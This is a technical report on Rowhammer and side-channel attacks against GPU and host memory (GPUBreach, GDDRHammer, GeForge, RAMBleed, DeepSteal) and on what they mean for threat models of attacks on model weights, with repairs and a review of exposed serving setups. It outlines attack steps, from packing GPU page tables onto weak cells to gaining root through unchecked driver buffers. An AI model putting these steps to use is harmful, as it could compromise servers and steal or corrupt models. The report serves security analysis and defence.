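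Saxena and colleagues tested PT-Guard in a simulator, where it slowed 25 benchmark programs by an average of 1.3 percent. Most of the delay came from checking ordinary data as well as page tables. A version that marks the protected groups with an extra identifier cut the slowdown to under 0.2 percent and needed only 71 bytes of storage on the processor. The simulated processor was simpler than most real ones, which the researchers say probably exaggerated the slowdown.

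After PT-Guard detects a corrupted entry, it can try to guess the original from neighbouring entries, which often have consecutive PFNs and identical flags. It then uses the MAC to check the guess. In tests, this repaired 70 percent of faulty entries when each bit had a 1 percent chance of flipping, and 93 percent when the chance was 0.2 percent. If no guess works, the processor has no safe address to use, so the system has to stop the program or even the whole machine. An attacker who keeps hammering could still take a model server offline this way.

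A crash is still much better than a takeover, because it doesn't give the attacker control of the kernel. PT-Guard would also protect page tables while leaving weights exposed, which is close to what weight-attack papers assume. However, it doesn't cover attacks on program instructions, such as the one on sudo, which Saxena and colleagues suggest other defences could deal with.

PT-Guard also protects only memory that the CPU's memory controller manages. It therefore doesn't protect page tables in a GPU's own memory, which would need a similar check in the GPU's memory controller. *GPUThor* includes page-table checks among the defences that could work on GPUs, but notes that their overhead there is unknown.

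## Does the host kernel's protection extend to the GPU?

Protecting a server's host page tables can still leave its GPU's page tables exposed, because NVIDIA's driver stores those in the card's own memory. The defences CATT, CTA and Copy-on-Flip manage only host DRAM. Lin and colleagues think designers could adapt several such defences to GPUs, but only with support from NVIDIA's driver.

In 2026, GPUBreach (Lin and colleagues) and GDDRHammer (Hu and colleagues) used corrupted GPU page tables to reach the host's memory. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) describes a third attack that did the same.

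### The GPU's page tables and the aperture field

The GPU's page table is a tree, like the processor's, but it usually ends in much larger pages. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the RTX A6000, a virtual address has 49 bits, as Hu and colleagues explain. With the default 2 MB pages, the card's MMU uses the first 28 bits to find the page and the last 21 to find a byte within it. The 28 bits select one entry at each of four levels:

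| Level | Address bits | Entries to choose from | Memory that one entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD3 | 2 | 4 | 128 TB |
| PD2 | 9 | 512 | 256 GB |
| PD1 | 9 | 512 | 512 MB |
| PD0 | 8 | 256 | 2 MB |

An entry in PD0, the lowest of these directories, usually gives the location of a 2 MB page, which makes it a page-table entry. If the driver has divided those 2 MB into 64 KB or 4 KB pages, the entry instead points to another table, which lists the smaller pages.

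The aperture field in each page-table entry determines whether the page-frame number refers to a page in the card's memory or the host's. Normally only the driver sets this field. But a GPU program that can write to its own page table can set it too, and can then use ordinary GPU instructions to read and write host memory.

The host's page tables can't block a GPU's accesses to host memory. The processor's memory management unit (MMU) uses those tables to check only the processor's own reads and writes, and the GPU reaches host memory separately, through direct memory access (DMA). Protecting the host's page tables from bit flips is therefore not enough to keep a GPU program out of the kernel's memory.

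### Getting a page table onto a weak cell

The driver initially keeps page tables away from user data. It stores the tables in 2 MB blocks, and Lin and colleagues found the first block between 64 and 128 MB away from the data. Hu and colleagues measured a gap of about 270 MB. Ordinary programs don't come close to filling the space for tables, since mapping all 48 GB of an A6000 once in 2 MB pages takes only 384 KB (24,576 entries of 16 bytes each).

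Both teams found that an attacker can break this separation by creating far more page tables than a normal program would. When the page tables' original space runs out, the driver starts putting new tables in the memory it uses for ordinary data. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about GDDRHammer and GeForge, attributes this to the default memory allocator.

Creating that many tables is harder on a GPU than on a processor because each entry normally maps a 2 MB page. A 2 MB block holds 131,072 of these 16-byte entries, so filling it with entries for different pages would take 256 GB of data. Even NVIDIA's B200, a much larger data-centre accelerator, has only 180 GB. Lin and colleagues found ways to make the driver use smaller pages with 8-byte entries. With 4 KB pages, 262,144 entries fill the block and map only 1 GB.

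Hu and colleagues kept the large pages and mapped the same data many times, as Seaborn and Dullien had done on laptops in 2015. When Lin and colleagues tried repeated mappings, their program crashed after filling at most four blocks. Neither team explains the difference. Both attacks worked in the end, so a driver update that blocked one method might not block the other.

The attacker then has to free a block containing a weak cell just when the driver needs memory for new page tables. Lin and colleagues used a timing side channel to find that moment.

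The driver never mixes page tables and user data within a 2 MB block, but an attacker can still control the rows on both sides of a row of page tables, as double-sided hammering requires. Hu and colleagues found that the order of the rows on the chip differs from the order of their addresses, so two rows in the attacker's block can be on either side of a row in the block of page tables. If the two orders matched, keeping the blocks separate should make double-sided hammering difficult, because a row of the A6000's memory, counted across all its banks, takes up only 768 KB of a block.

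### From one flip to all of the card's memory

The three attacks follow the same general course:

1. An ordinary GPU program hammers its own memory, finds a weak cell in a suitable position, and gets the driver to put a page table there.
2. The program hammers the neighbouring rows again until a bit flip redirects an entry in that table.
3. If the redirected entry gives the program control of a page table, it can map any page on the card.
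4. The program changes the aperture field in one of its entries so that the entry refers to host memory.

In GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, the corrupted entry points to another real page table, so the attacker must place two tables, one on the weak cell and one at the destination. Hu and colleagues calculated the destination from the position of the weak bit and put the second table there before hammering.

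Lin and colleagues hammered first, then checked whether the entry led to one of their own data pages. If it did, they replaced that page with a page table. The check succeeded in 44 percent of 50 attempts, so an attacker would need about 2.3 attempts on average. Gaining control of the GPU's memory took an average of 17 seconds, not counting the earlier search for weak cells.

GeForge needs only one real table in the right place. Wan and colleagues corrupted a PD0 entry that pointed to a table of small pages, redirecting it to a fake table they had written in their own data. The MMU used the fake table as if the driver had created it. GDDRHammer also corrupts a PD0 entry, but there PD0 serves as the last-level page table because the driver uses 2 MB pages. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes the difference as GeForge attacking the last-level page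 directory instead of the last-level page table.

Someone may be able to attack a model without going beyond the GPU. Once Lin and colleagues controlled the card's page tables, they could copy a language model with about 7 billion parameters in a minute and a half. They could also steal a private key from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, even though each key was on the card for less than a millisecond. An attacker with the same control could overwrite the weights just as freely. Anyone writing a threat model for weight attacks on a GPU therefore has to explain why the card's page tables are safe, even if the host is secure.

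### How many cards are vulnerable

GDDRHammer provides the best evidence of how common the problem is. Hu and colleagues tested 25 workstation cards, all with Samsung memory. They found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards but on none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. The Ada cards go longer between refreshes, which let the team fit in 36 memory accesses instead of 27. The lack of flips despite the extra accesses suggests that the newer memory has better defences, though the researchers don't know what they are.

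On the vulnerable cards, the team reports an average of 129 flips per bank, 64 times as many as *GPUHammer* found. This figure is an estimate, because the researchers didn't hammer every row. They hammered randomly chosen rows for six hours on each card, which produced about 28 flips per card, and divided the number of flips by the amount of memory hammered. The average was 1,032 flips per gigabyte, or 129 per 128 MB bank.

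The researchers tested four whole banks on one A6000 and found 379 bit flips, about 95 per bank. The *GPUHammer* code produced 11 in the same banks. The cards varied widely, from 233 flips per gigabyte to 4,051.

Few of these flips are suitable for attacking a page table. Only 16 of the 128 bits in a PD0 entry, or 12.5 percent, can redirect it to a useful place on the card. The hammered rows must also be in a different 2 MB block from the table. For two rows 768 KB apart, the chance that a block boundary falls between them is 768/2,048, or 37.5 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.7 percent, which Hu and colleagues treat as a lower bound. They found that 9.2 percent of flips were usable, because many victim rows were more than 768 KB from the rows that disturbed them. The attack needs only one usable flip, and an average vulnerable card would therefore have about 12 in each bank.

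GeForge showed that the problem isn't limited to the A6000. It reported 1,171 bit flips on the GeForce RTX 3060, a popular desktop card, and 202 on a workstation card, according to Schneier on Security. These totals aren't directly comparable with GDDRHammer's average per bank.

The evidence is also narrow in other ways. The peer reviewers of *GDDRHammer* pointed out that the full attack was demonstrated on only one model of card, with memory from one manufacturer and ECC off. *GPUThor* later corrupted page tables on an A6000 with ECC on.

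### What the IOMMU blocks

With the IOMMU off, a GPU can access any part of the host's physical memory. In 100 trials, GDDRHammer took an average of 63.2 seconds to flip a bit and reach host memory. Hu and colleagues then read and changed a secret value belonging to another process. The victim program printed the secret's address, so the trials leave out the time a real attacker might spend looking for it. Wan and colleagues also report reaching host memory with the IOMMU off and gaining root.

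An attacker who can write to all of host memory can edit the host's page tables directly. The trusted-kernel assumption then fails, even though no bit in host DRAM has flipped and the host's Rowhammer defences have worked as intended.

The IOMMU prevents this kind of direct access. It gives each device its own set of address translations, which the host kernel controls. When the IOMMU is on, it looks up the host address from a GPU page-table entry and rejects it unless the kernel has made a page available to the GPU at that address. An attacker can still put any address in the GPU's page table, but the IOMMU will reject most addresses.

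According to Schneier on Security, GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA and AMD both recommend turning it on. An operator who follows this advice would keep both attacks from getting beyond the card. Hu and colleagues say they assume the card's default configuration, but they don't mention the IOMMU in their threat model, so a reader could easily conclude that their route to the host works on any server with a vulnerable card.

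GPUBreach reached the host with the IOMMU on:

| | GDDRHammer | GeForge | GPUBreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with real flips | 16 RTX A6000s | RTX 3060 and a workstation card | One RTX A6000 |
| Flips found | 129 per bank on average | 1,171 and 202 | 34 in six banks |
| Where the corrupted entry leads | Another page table | A fake page table | Another page table |
| IOMMU during the attack on the host | Off | Off | On |
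| Result on the host | Access to all memory | Access to all memory, then root | Root |

### Why GPUBreach could still reach the kernel

A GPU needs access to some host memory to work, so the IOMMU has to allow that access. The driver sets up shared buffers in host DRAM to exchange information with the card. One holds a queue of messages from the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the card that runs NVIDIA's firmware. Another holds reports from the GPU's MMU about failed memory accesses.

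NVIDIA's driver treats the contents of these buffers as correct, because normally only NVIDIA's firmware and hardware write to them. But the IOMMU can't distinguish between a write from the GSP and a write from an attacker's program on the same card, because both come from the same device and go to memory that the device may use. After taking over the GPU's page tables, Lin and colleagues could therefore change the messages before the driver read them.

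The attack put a false value in the message field that gives the message's length. The driver copies each message into a fixed amount of kernel memory without checking that it will fit, so the copy ran past the end of this space and overwrote some of the driver's own records, including the address for its next write. The team could then make the driver write four bytes to almost any address in the kernel. They used this to change the kernel's record of which user was running their process, which gave the process root privileges.

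The IOMMU never failed. The GPU wrote only to a buffer it had permission to use, and the driver did the rest of the damage from the CPU, where the IOMMU doesn't apply.

Besides the message queue, Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. More than a dozen fields in the reports of failed accesses go unchecked. Some of the missing checks are in the driver's source code, but only for debugging, and NVIDIA leaves them out of the versions it releases to customers.

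Security researchers already knew that an IOMMU can't fully protect a host from a malicious device. Thunderclap, an earlier project, attacked operating systems that had the IOMMU on, but the attacker had to plug a custom device into the machine. GPUBreach needs no physical access because an ordinary program can take control of a GPU that is already installed.

Someone could object that GPUBreach doesn't contradict the trusted-kernel assumption. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack on the host exploits "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver". Threat models such as Yao and colleagues' exclude such bugs. If NVIDIA fixes them, this route to the host will close.

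The objection is fair, but it applies only to the final step. The attackers gained control of the GPU's memory without using these bugs, and an ordinary program couldn't have reached the bugs without that control. NVIDIA had also released the driver only a few months before the study, so an administrator who had installed every available update could have been running the same version.

GPUBreach also relied on the attacker learning where the kernel was in memory through a separate side channel, which Lin and colleagues assumed but didn't demonstrate.

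### Driver versions and simulated flips

Lin and colleagues ran their main experiments on driver version 580.95.05. They confirmed that the attack on the host works on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and found that it doesn't depend on the GPU model.

The researchers also tried the attack on two other cards, a laptop RTX 3080 and the L4, a server card from the Ada generation. They observed no bit flips on either card, so they simulated the flips and carried out the rest of the attack. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) says that the team verified the driver flaw on additional GPUs. This is accurate, but the tests don't show that a real attacker could get control of those cards' page tables in the first place.

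The study's peer reviewers raised the same concern, noting that the researchers had demonstrated the complete attack on a single GPU. The lack of bit flips on the L4 is some reassurance, and *GPUThor* didn't find any either. But the simulated runs show that if someone finds a way to flip suitable bits on an L4, the host's kernel will do little to stop the attack unless NVIDIA has fixed the driver.

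### Possible repairs

The most direct fix would be to keep the GPU's page tables permanently separate from user data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver could reserve a fixed area for the tables, so that filling it would no longer push new tables into the attacker's part of memory. This is essentially CATT for GPUs. An attacker might still try to make the GPU's MMU hammer the tables, as PThammer does on a CPU, but the researchers expect this to be harder on a GPU because its memory takes longer to respond.

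A gap between the two areas would have to account for the chip's physical layout. Hu and colleagues found some flips as many as 15 rows away from the hammered rows, counting by address. A driver that left one or two rows empty by address alone could still leave a page table physically next to an attacker's data.

Smaller changes would make the attacks harder without ruling them out. The driver could put page tables in random places, which would make it hard to predict where a redirected entry leads. It could also restrict small pages. GPUBreach would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory, but some transfers between the GPU and the host could become up to 256 times slower. The restriction would probably do little against GDDRHammer, which uses 2 MB pages.

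To protect the host, NVIDIA could change the driver to treat all data from the GPU as untrusted. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver copy each value to a separate buffer and check it there before using it. Without the copy, a GPU under an attacker's control could change the value between the check and its use. The driver has dozens of unchecked places, so fixing only the message queue would leave other possible routes of attack.

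Lin and colleagues believe integrity codes like PT-Guard's would stop their attack completely. Building such codes into the card's memory controller would protect only future GPUs.

| Repair | What it would stop | What an attacker could still do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the IOMMU | Direct access to all host memory | Control the GPU and attack the driver's shared buffers | A change of settings |
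| Check all data from the GPU | GPUBreach's route from the buffers to the kernel | Control the GPU, including any model on it | A driver update |
| Keep page tables apart from user data | Flips in GPU page tables, if the gap is wide enough | Flip bits in weights | A driver update |
| Add integrity codes to page tables | Use of corrupted entries | Flip bits in weights, or crash the GPU | Probably new hardware |

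The first two repairs would protect the host's kernel but leave the model open to an attacker who controls the GPU. The last two would bring GPUs close to meeting the trusted-kernel assumption.

### What NVIDIA has done

It is unclear whether NVIDIA had repaired its driver by December 2026. Its known responses to the attacks consist of advice to customers.

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its July 2025 security notice, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. In June 2026, the University of Toronto Mississauga still described an update as possible. NVIDIA advised Hu and colleagues to make sure ECC is on, but this does not address the unchecked values in the driver.

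NVIDIA's August 2026 notice on GPUThor also gives guidance. OSG told its members that GPUThor had no CVE, the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw. The lack of a CVE is understandable for a weakness in memory chips, which affects many manufacturers, but the missing checks in NVIDIA's driver are ordinary software bugs that NVIDIA can fix. A CVE for those bugs, with a list of affected versions, would let administrators check whether their driver is safe.

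*GPUThor* also reports gaining root with the IOMMU on, which is some indirect evidence that the problem lasted into 2026. The attack may have been tested on an older driver, so this doesn't rule out a later fix. But until NVIDIA identifies a version that fixes the bugs, an operator can't assume that a fully updated driver will protect the kernel from a compromised GPU.

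## What side channels do to the assumption

Lin and colleagues assumed that a side channel would reveal the kernel's location. Side channels leak information through physical effects of computation, such as the time a memory access takes.

The trusted-kernel assumption concerns only integrity, meaning that an attacker can't alter the kernel. Threat models often merge this with secrecy, the claim that an attacker can't learn what the kernel contains. In *JITterFlip*, Wang and colleagues cover both with one assumption about memory protection.

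An attacker who controls a page table can read memory as well as change it, so losing integrity means losing secrecy too. The reverse isn't true, because someone could read the whole kernel without changing any page-table entries. But leaked information can make it much easier to aim a bit flip, and some secrets, such as a root password, directly give an attacker extra rights.

### What timing reveals about memory

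If a program alternates between two addresses in different rows of the same bank, the memory must close one row and open the other every time. This takes measurably longer than alternating between banks, so an ordinary program can time many pairs of addresses to work out how its pages map to banks and rows.

Timing measurements undermine Linux's rule that only root can look up physical addresses. In *RAMBleed*, Kwong, Genkin and colleagues got Linux to give them a continuous 2 MB block of physical memory, but they didn't know where it started relative to a 2 MB boundary. Each of the 512 possible starting positions produced a different pattern of pages that shared a bank. Measuring fewer than ten distances between such pages was usually enough to identify the right position, and the method worked every time. Lin and colleagues used the same timing effect to map a GPU's memory, which took about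 half an hour per bank.

Timing can also reveal when the system creates a page table. GPUBreach's signal came from unified virtual memory, an NVIDIA feature that moves data to the host when the card is full, which makes the next access to that data noticeably slower. Lin and colleagues filled the card until it had room for just one more page. A normal allocation still fitted, but one that also needed a new block of page tables didn't, so the driver had to move something out. The attacker could tell from the resulting delay that the driver had just created a block of tables. Later blocks followed at regular intervals, so the attacker could predict the next one and free the weak memory just before the driver created it. On the host, an attacker may not even need a side channel, because Linux openly reports how much memory its page tables use.

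The third leak reveals the kernel's location. Linux loads the kernel at a random address each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can write to any address still doesn't know which one to choose. But x86-64 machines have only about 500 possible positions for the kernel, which is about nine bits of randomness. One way to find the right position is through the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses where a program will jump next. The predictor looks up its records using only part of an instruction's address, so two jumps at different addresses can share a record. An attacker can time jumps at many addresses. An unusual delay suggests that a jump shares a record with one in the kernel, which reveals part of the kernel jump's address.

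These leaks weaken any defence that depends on hiding the memory layout from an attacker. For example, Lin and colleagues suggest placing GPU page tables at random, but this would help less if timing revealed where the tables were. A wide enough gap around the tables would work even if the attacker knew their location.

### Meltdown and page-table isolation

Until 2018, Linux included the kernel's addresses in every program's page tables, with a flag that allowed only the kernel to use them. This was fast, because the processor could enter the kernel without changing page tables. Then researchers found that many processors enforced the flag too late. The attack known as Meltdown exploited the delay:

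1. A program tries to load a byte from a kernel address.
2. The processor passes the byte to the next few instructions before it finishes checking the flag.
3. Those instructions use the byte's value to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory, and load that place into the cache.
4. The processor then notices the violation and cancels the results, but the cache doesn't change back. The program times an access to each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

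Meltdown broke secrecy even though the page tables were correct and the attacker changed nothing in the kernel. Linux maps all of physical memory at kernel addresses, so the attack could read other programs' data, including the weights of a model in host DRAM.

Kernel page-table isolation removes kernel addresses from a program's page tables instead of relying on the flag. While the program runs, its tables keep only the few kernel pages needed to enter and leave the kernel, which switches to a full set of tables on entry. The processor then has no translation for the address a Meltdown attack targets, so it has no byte to pass on. The remaining kernel pages can still help an attacker work out where the kernel is.

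The processor has to switch between the two sets at every system call and interrupt, so programs that often call the kernel slow down the most. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines* reports that rushed patches for Meltdown and a related flaw, Spectre, slowed many chips considerably and left some computers unusable. Newer processors fix Meltdown in hardware, so Linux normally leaves the isolation off on them.

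Page-table isolation removes the kernel's addresses from the attacker's page tables, but this doesn't stop Spectre. In one version, the attacker trains the branch predictor so that the kernel briefly jumps to the wrong instructions, which load a secret and leave a trace in the cache. This still works because the kernel itself loads the secret, and it needs access to its own memory.

### Leaks between guests, hosts and programs since 2025

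VMScape, a Spectre attack from researchers at ETH Zurich, crosses the boundary between a virtual machine and its host, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports that it leaked 32 bytes per second and took about 18 minutes to recover secrets such as encryption keys. The attack read the memory of QEMU, an ordinary host program that helps run virtual machines, rather than the host's kernel, which earlier fixes already protected from guests.

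Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest stops running and before QEMU resumes, according to *CVE-2025-40300 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. This typically slows performance by about 1 percent, and by more for workloads that switch often between the guest and QEMU. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* says other methods may be faster on some of its processors. AMD's Zen 6 processors won't need the fix because they isolate the predictor's records in hardware, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026). VMScape affects AMD's five earlier Zen generations.

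In November 2026, Google warned about three timing flaws in AMD's Turin server processors, which use Zen 5. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines and on the host. But inside a virtual machine, a program could still infer data from the kernel or other programs running on the same processor core. The affected machines include Google's G4 series, which has NVIDIA GPUs. Customers had to install a patch from their operating system's supplier and then stop and start the virtual machine, because a reboot wasn't enough. AMD said the fix might affect performance. Neither company reported any real attacks, and AMD rated the flaws difficult to exploit.

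Researchers disclosed an attack called Branch Target Reuse in September 2026. It runs from an ordinary program on the same machine, which is also where Yao and colleagues place their attacker on model weights. Linux lets programs supply small filters, which the kernel compiles into machine code. When the kernel deletes a filter and reuses its memory, the branch predictor may still hold a record of the old code and send the processor to the wrong place in the new code. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, the researchers used this to read arbitrary memory on modern Intel processors despite all existing defences.

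They extracted the hash of the root password, a scrambled version that an attacker can use to try to guess the original. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* points out that the hash isn't the password itself. If the password is weak, though, the leak could give an attacker root access, and so full control of the kernel, without any bit flips. Linux developers released fixes in July, before the attack became public. The kernel now clears the predictor when it reuses this kind of memory, as OSV's *CVE-2026-64508* describes.

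Other attacks work in the opposite direction, from host to guest. *SKYFALL* (2026) shows how privileged software on an AMD machine can read data from confidential virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a related attack, Mior, can also change their memory, so it breaks integrity as well as secrecy.

A processor flaw can also break the kernel's integrity directly. In 2026, AMD disclosed a fault in its older Zen 2 processors that lets an attacker corrupt a cache of decoded instructions. This could allow an ordinary program to run code with kernel privileges, according to OpenNET's *Уязвимость в CPU AMD Zen 2, позволяющая повысить привилегии*, a Russian news report. A threat model that excludes side channels wouldn't rule out this attack.

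### Reading memory by hammering it

RAMBleed infers secret bits from whether a weak memory cell flips, which depends on the cells directly above and below it. The attacker puts a weak cell from their own memory between two copies of the victim's secret and sets it to 1. If the secret bit is 0, the column holds 0-1-0 and hammering flips the middle bit. If it is 1, the column holds 1-1-1 and the middle bit stays the same. The attacker then reads their own cell to learn the secret bit.

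The attacker doesn't need permission to access the secret. On the test machine, each row held two 4 KB pages, so the attacker could own one and the victim the other. When the attacker read their own page, the memory activated the whole row.

Kwong and colleagues could read 3 to 4 bits per second with this method. In a full attack on OpenSSH, a program for secure remote logins, they read parts of a private key at 0.3 bits per second with 82 percent accuracy. They then used the redundant information in the key to fill in the gaps and correct the errors. The attack can also work with ECC, because the delay from correcting a bit reveals the flip.

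All the bit flips occur in the attacker's own memory, so defences that check the victim's data for changes don't detect the attack. Haenel, Genkin and colleagues later found another way to leak information by hammering, using bit flips to sense how much power the memory draws.

### How DeepSteal recovered weights

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) adapted RAMBleed to steal a model's weights. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and knows the model's architecture but not its weights. They assume that the kernel's data is safe from tampering.

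RAMBleed needs two copies of the secret, but PyTorch, the software that ran the model, kept only one copy of the weights ready for use. The researchers therefore put the weights on one side of the weak cell and their own data on the other. They chose their data so the cell would flip only if the secret bit matched their own.

Each round of the attack had four steps:

1. The attacker fills most of the machine's memory, which forces Linux to move the model's weights to disk.
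2. The attacker releases pages next to known weak cells.
3. When the model next runs, Linux loads the weights into those pages. A cache side channel shows which layer is running, so the attacker can release pages in small batches and know which weights went where.
4. The attacker hammers the memory and checks which of their own bits flipped.

The test machine had an Intel desktop processor and 8 GB of DDR3 memory, in which 71 percent of pages had at least one weak cell. The main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million 8-bit weights. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers had recovered more than 90 percent of the top bits and every bit of 55 to 63 percent of the weights. When they concentrated on top bits, they still recovered 68 percent of the other bits. The attack recovered roughly 70 bits per second of hammering, about 20 times RAMBleed's rate.

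Learning the top bit of a signed 8-bit weight gives its sign and halves its possible range, and each further bit halves the range again. The researchers used these ranges to train a copy of the model on about 8 percent of the original training images. They fixed the weights they knew completely and kept partly known weights within their ranges, pulling them towards the middle. The other weights could take any value.

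These are the results for ResNet-18 on a set of small photographs with ten classes:

| What the attacker knows | Days of attack | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | None | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Top bits after 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Top bits after 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Top bits after 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.7% | 90.6% |
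| All recovered bits after 4,000 rounds | 17.3 | 89.2% | 90.6% |
| The whole model | None | 93.2% | 100% |

According to the paper's abstract, the copies are more than 90 percent accurate, but the highest accuracy in its detailed results for this dataset is 89.4 percent, for the larger ResNet-34. The times also appear to exclude preparation, which took about 33 seconds per round and would add a day and a half to 4,000 rounds.

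The researchers also used the copies to design small changes to images that would fool the original model. The original's accuracy fell to 1.9 percent on images altered using the best ResNet-18 copy, compared with 62.6 percent when the attacker knew only the architecture.

DeepSteal relies on Linux moving weights to disk, a feature that is turned off on many servers. Its first step, filling memory, also breaks down Linux's usual separation of page tables from user pages, which makes the tables easier to attack. DeepSteal's threat model therefore needs an extra defence, such as a working version of CATT, to justify assuming that those tables are safe.

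### Does a weight attacker need to know the weights?

*DeepHammer* searches a copy of the model for damaging bits, which requires knowing the model's weights. Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows them because many services use published models and side channels can leak private ones.

The first reason is strong for published models. The second was weak in 2020 because the side channels known then mostly revealed a model's architecture. Rakin and colleagues wrote a year later that none had yet recovered detailed weights. All three *DeepHammer* researchers also worked on *DeepSteal*, which provided some of the missing evidence.

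The researchers didn't test whether the copies were good enough to plan a weight attack. Knowing the top bits would certainly help, since searches for damaging bits almost always choose them. An attacker also needs to know each bit's current value, because a weak cell may flip in only one direction. But a copy that agrees with the original on 90 percent of images might still lead the attacker to the wrong bits.

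Size is a bigger problem, because a language model with 8 billion weights is about 730 times as large as ResNet-18. At the same rate, recovering its top bits would take about 20 years. Some Spectre attacks are much faster and have read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 KB per second. If the machine stayed unpatched, copying 16 GB of weights from host memory at that speed would take about 11 days.

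Corrupting the GPU's page tables, as Lin and colleagues did, is by far the quickest of these methods for getting the weights of a large private model. But a paper that assumes the page tables are intact can't use this method to explain how its attacker got the weights.

The objection doesn't apply to every weight attack, since Abumandour and colleagues damaged models without knowing their parameters. It also matters less in research on defences, where it makes sense to assume a strong attacker. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a defence against targeted bit flips and assume that the attacker knows the whole model and how the defence works.

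### What a threat model should say about secrecy

A threat model should state separately what the attacker can change and what the attacker can learn. Kwong and colleagues nearly do this by assuming that the operating system works correctly and, as a separate condition, that the victim leaks nothing through the processor's usual side channels. Yao and colleagues allow an attacker who can use side channels to find physical addresses but cannot tamper with page tables, so their assumption also covers only integrity.

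The same distinction applies to defences:

| Measure | Effect on changes to the kernel | Effect on reading secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Guard rows around kernel memory, as in CATT | Block hammering from neighbouring user rows | Should keep RAMBleed away from kernel data, but not from other programs |
| ECC | Corrects single flips | RAMBleed can still work by timing the corrections |
| Integrity codes on page tables, as in PT-Guard | Detect corrupted entries | None |
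| Kernel page-table isolation | None | Blocks Meltdown |
| Clearing the branch predictor | None | Blocks VMScape and Branch Target Reuse |

It is safest to assume that the attacker knows how memory is laid out, when the system creates page tables and where the kernel is. If page tables are safe only while this information stays secret, the threat model should include that secrecy as an assumption, along with an explanation of what prevents the timing attacks.

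A claim that kernel memory itself is secret needs to specify the processor, the patches and the date. AMD originally said that Zen 5 processors weren't vulnerable to two of the three flaws in Google's warning, and later corrected this. A researcher who relied on the original statement would have been wrong about what an attacker could read on a Zen 5 Turin server, but not necessarily about whether the attacker could change its page tables.

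## Which ways of serving models are exposed?

To hammer a model's memory, an attacker has to run a program on the hardware that holds the model. Only some ways of serving a model let strangers do this. Exposure also depends on the type of memory and its settings. Every NVIDIA card on which researchers have reported bit flips so far uses GDDR6, whereas the largest models usually run on data-centre cards with HBM.

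### The settings that GPUBreach needs

GPUBreach depends on settings that differ from one server to another. According to Lin and colleagues, they affect the attack as follows:

| Feature | If it is off | If it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Unified virtual memory | Attack fails | Attack works |
| ECC | Attack works | Attack fails |
| IOMMU | Attack works | Attack works |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Attack works | Attack works |
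| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Attack works | Unknown |
| Confidential computing | Attack works | Unknown |

The attack needs unified virtual memory because that was the only way the team could get small memory pages. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 supports it, and it is available in most setups where customers share a GPU.

Turning it off isn't a general defence, because attackers can hammer without it, and Hu and colleagues corrupted page tables using the large default pages. The entry for ECC is also out of date, since *GPUThor* later bypassed ECC on the same model of card.

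### A workstation with one user

On a personal workstation, the most likely source of an attack is downloaded software. The Next Web's examples are a model from the internet, a package that a training script installs, and a sandboxed AI agent. Such software can use the GPU without root access, and GPUBreach could give it that access.

A page-table attack may add little risk to the model itself if the attacker's software runs under the owner's account, because that software can usually edit the model file on disk without hammering memory. The attack matters more if the model runs under a separate account, or if a sandbox blocks the software from the owner's files but lets it use the GPU.

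The default settings help the attacker. *GPUThor* reports that the IOMMU is often off, including on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Lin and colleagues expect some people who don't share their card to leave ECC off too, because it slows the card and takes up memory, and no earlier GPU attack had threatened them.

### Containers that share a GPU

A container keeps a program and its files apart from other programs, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. Containers can share a GPU by time-slicing, in which the card switches between programs while their data stays in its memory. They can also share it through MPS, which runs the programs at the same time on different parts of the card. Neither method gives each customer separate memory chips, so one customer's data can be in a memory row next to another's.

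Containers that share a GPU are the most exposed of the common arrangements. *GPUHammer* damaged models on a time-sliced card, and Lin and colleagues report that GPUBreach works with time-slicing or MPS. Because the containers share a kernel, an attacker who becomes root on the host can control all of them, including those that don't use the GPU.

A shared GPU also lets an attacker watch other customers' activity. In their attack on an encryption library, Lin and colleagues tracked the amount of free GPU memory, which any program can look up. When it changed suddenly, they knew that the victim had just started using the GPU and that they should look for the victim's key.

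GPUBreach starts by filling the GPU's memory, and needs about 16 GB to pack the vulnerable block with page-table entries. A model server that reserves most of a 48 GB card might not leave enough memory for the attack, although the team did copy the weights of a language model from a running server.

With ECC on, sharing a card may make a takeover even harder. *GPUThor* assumes a single user because its attack has to predict where the driver will put data, which is easier when nobody else is using the card. But an attacker could still cause an uncorrectable error, which on these cards stops everyone's programs.

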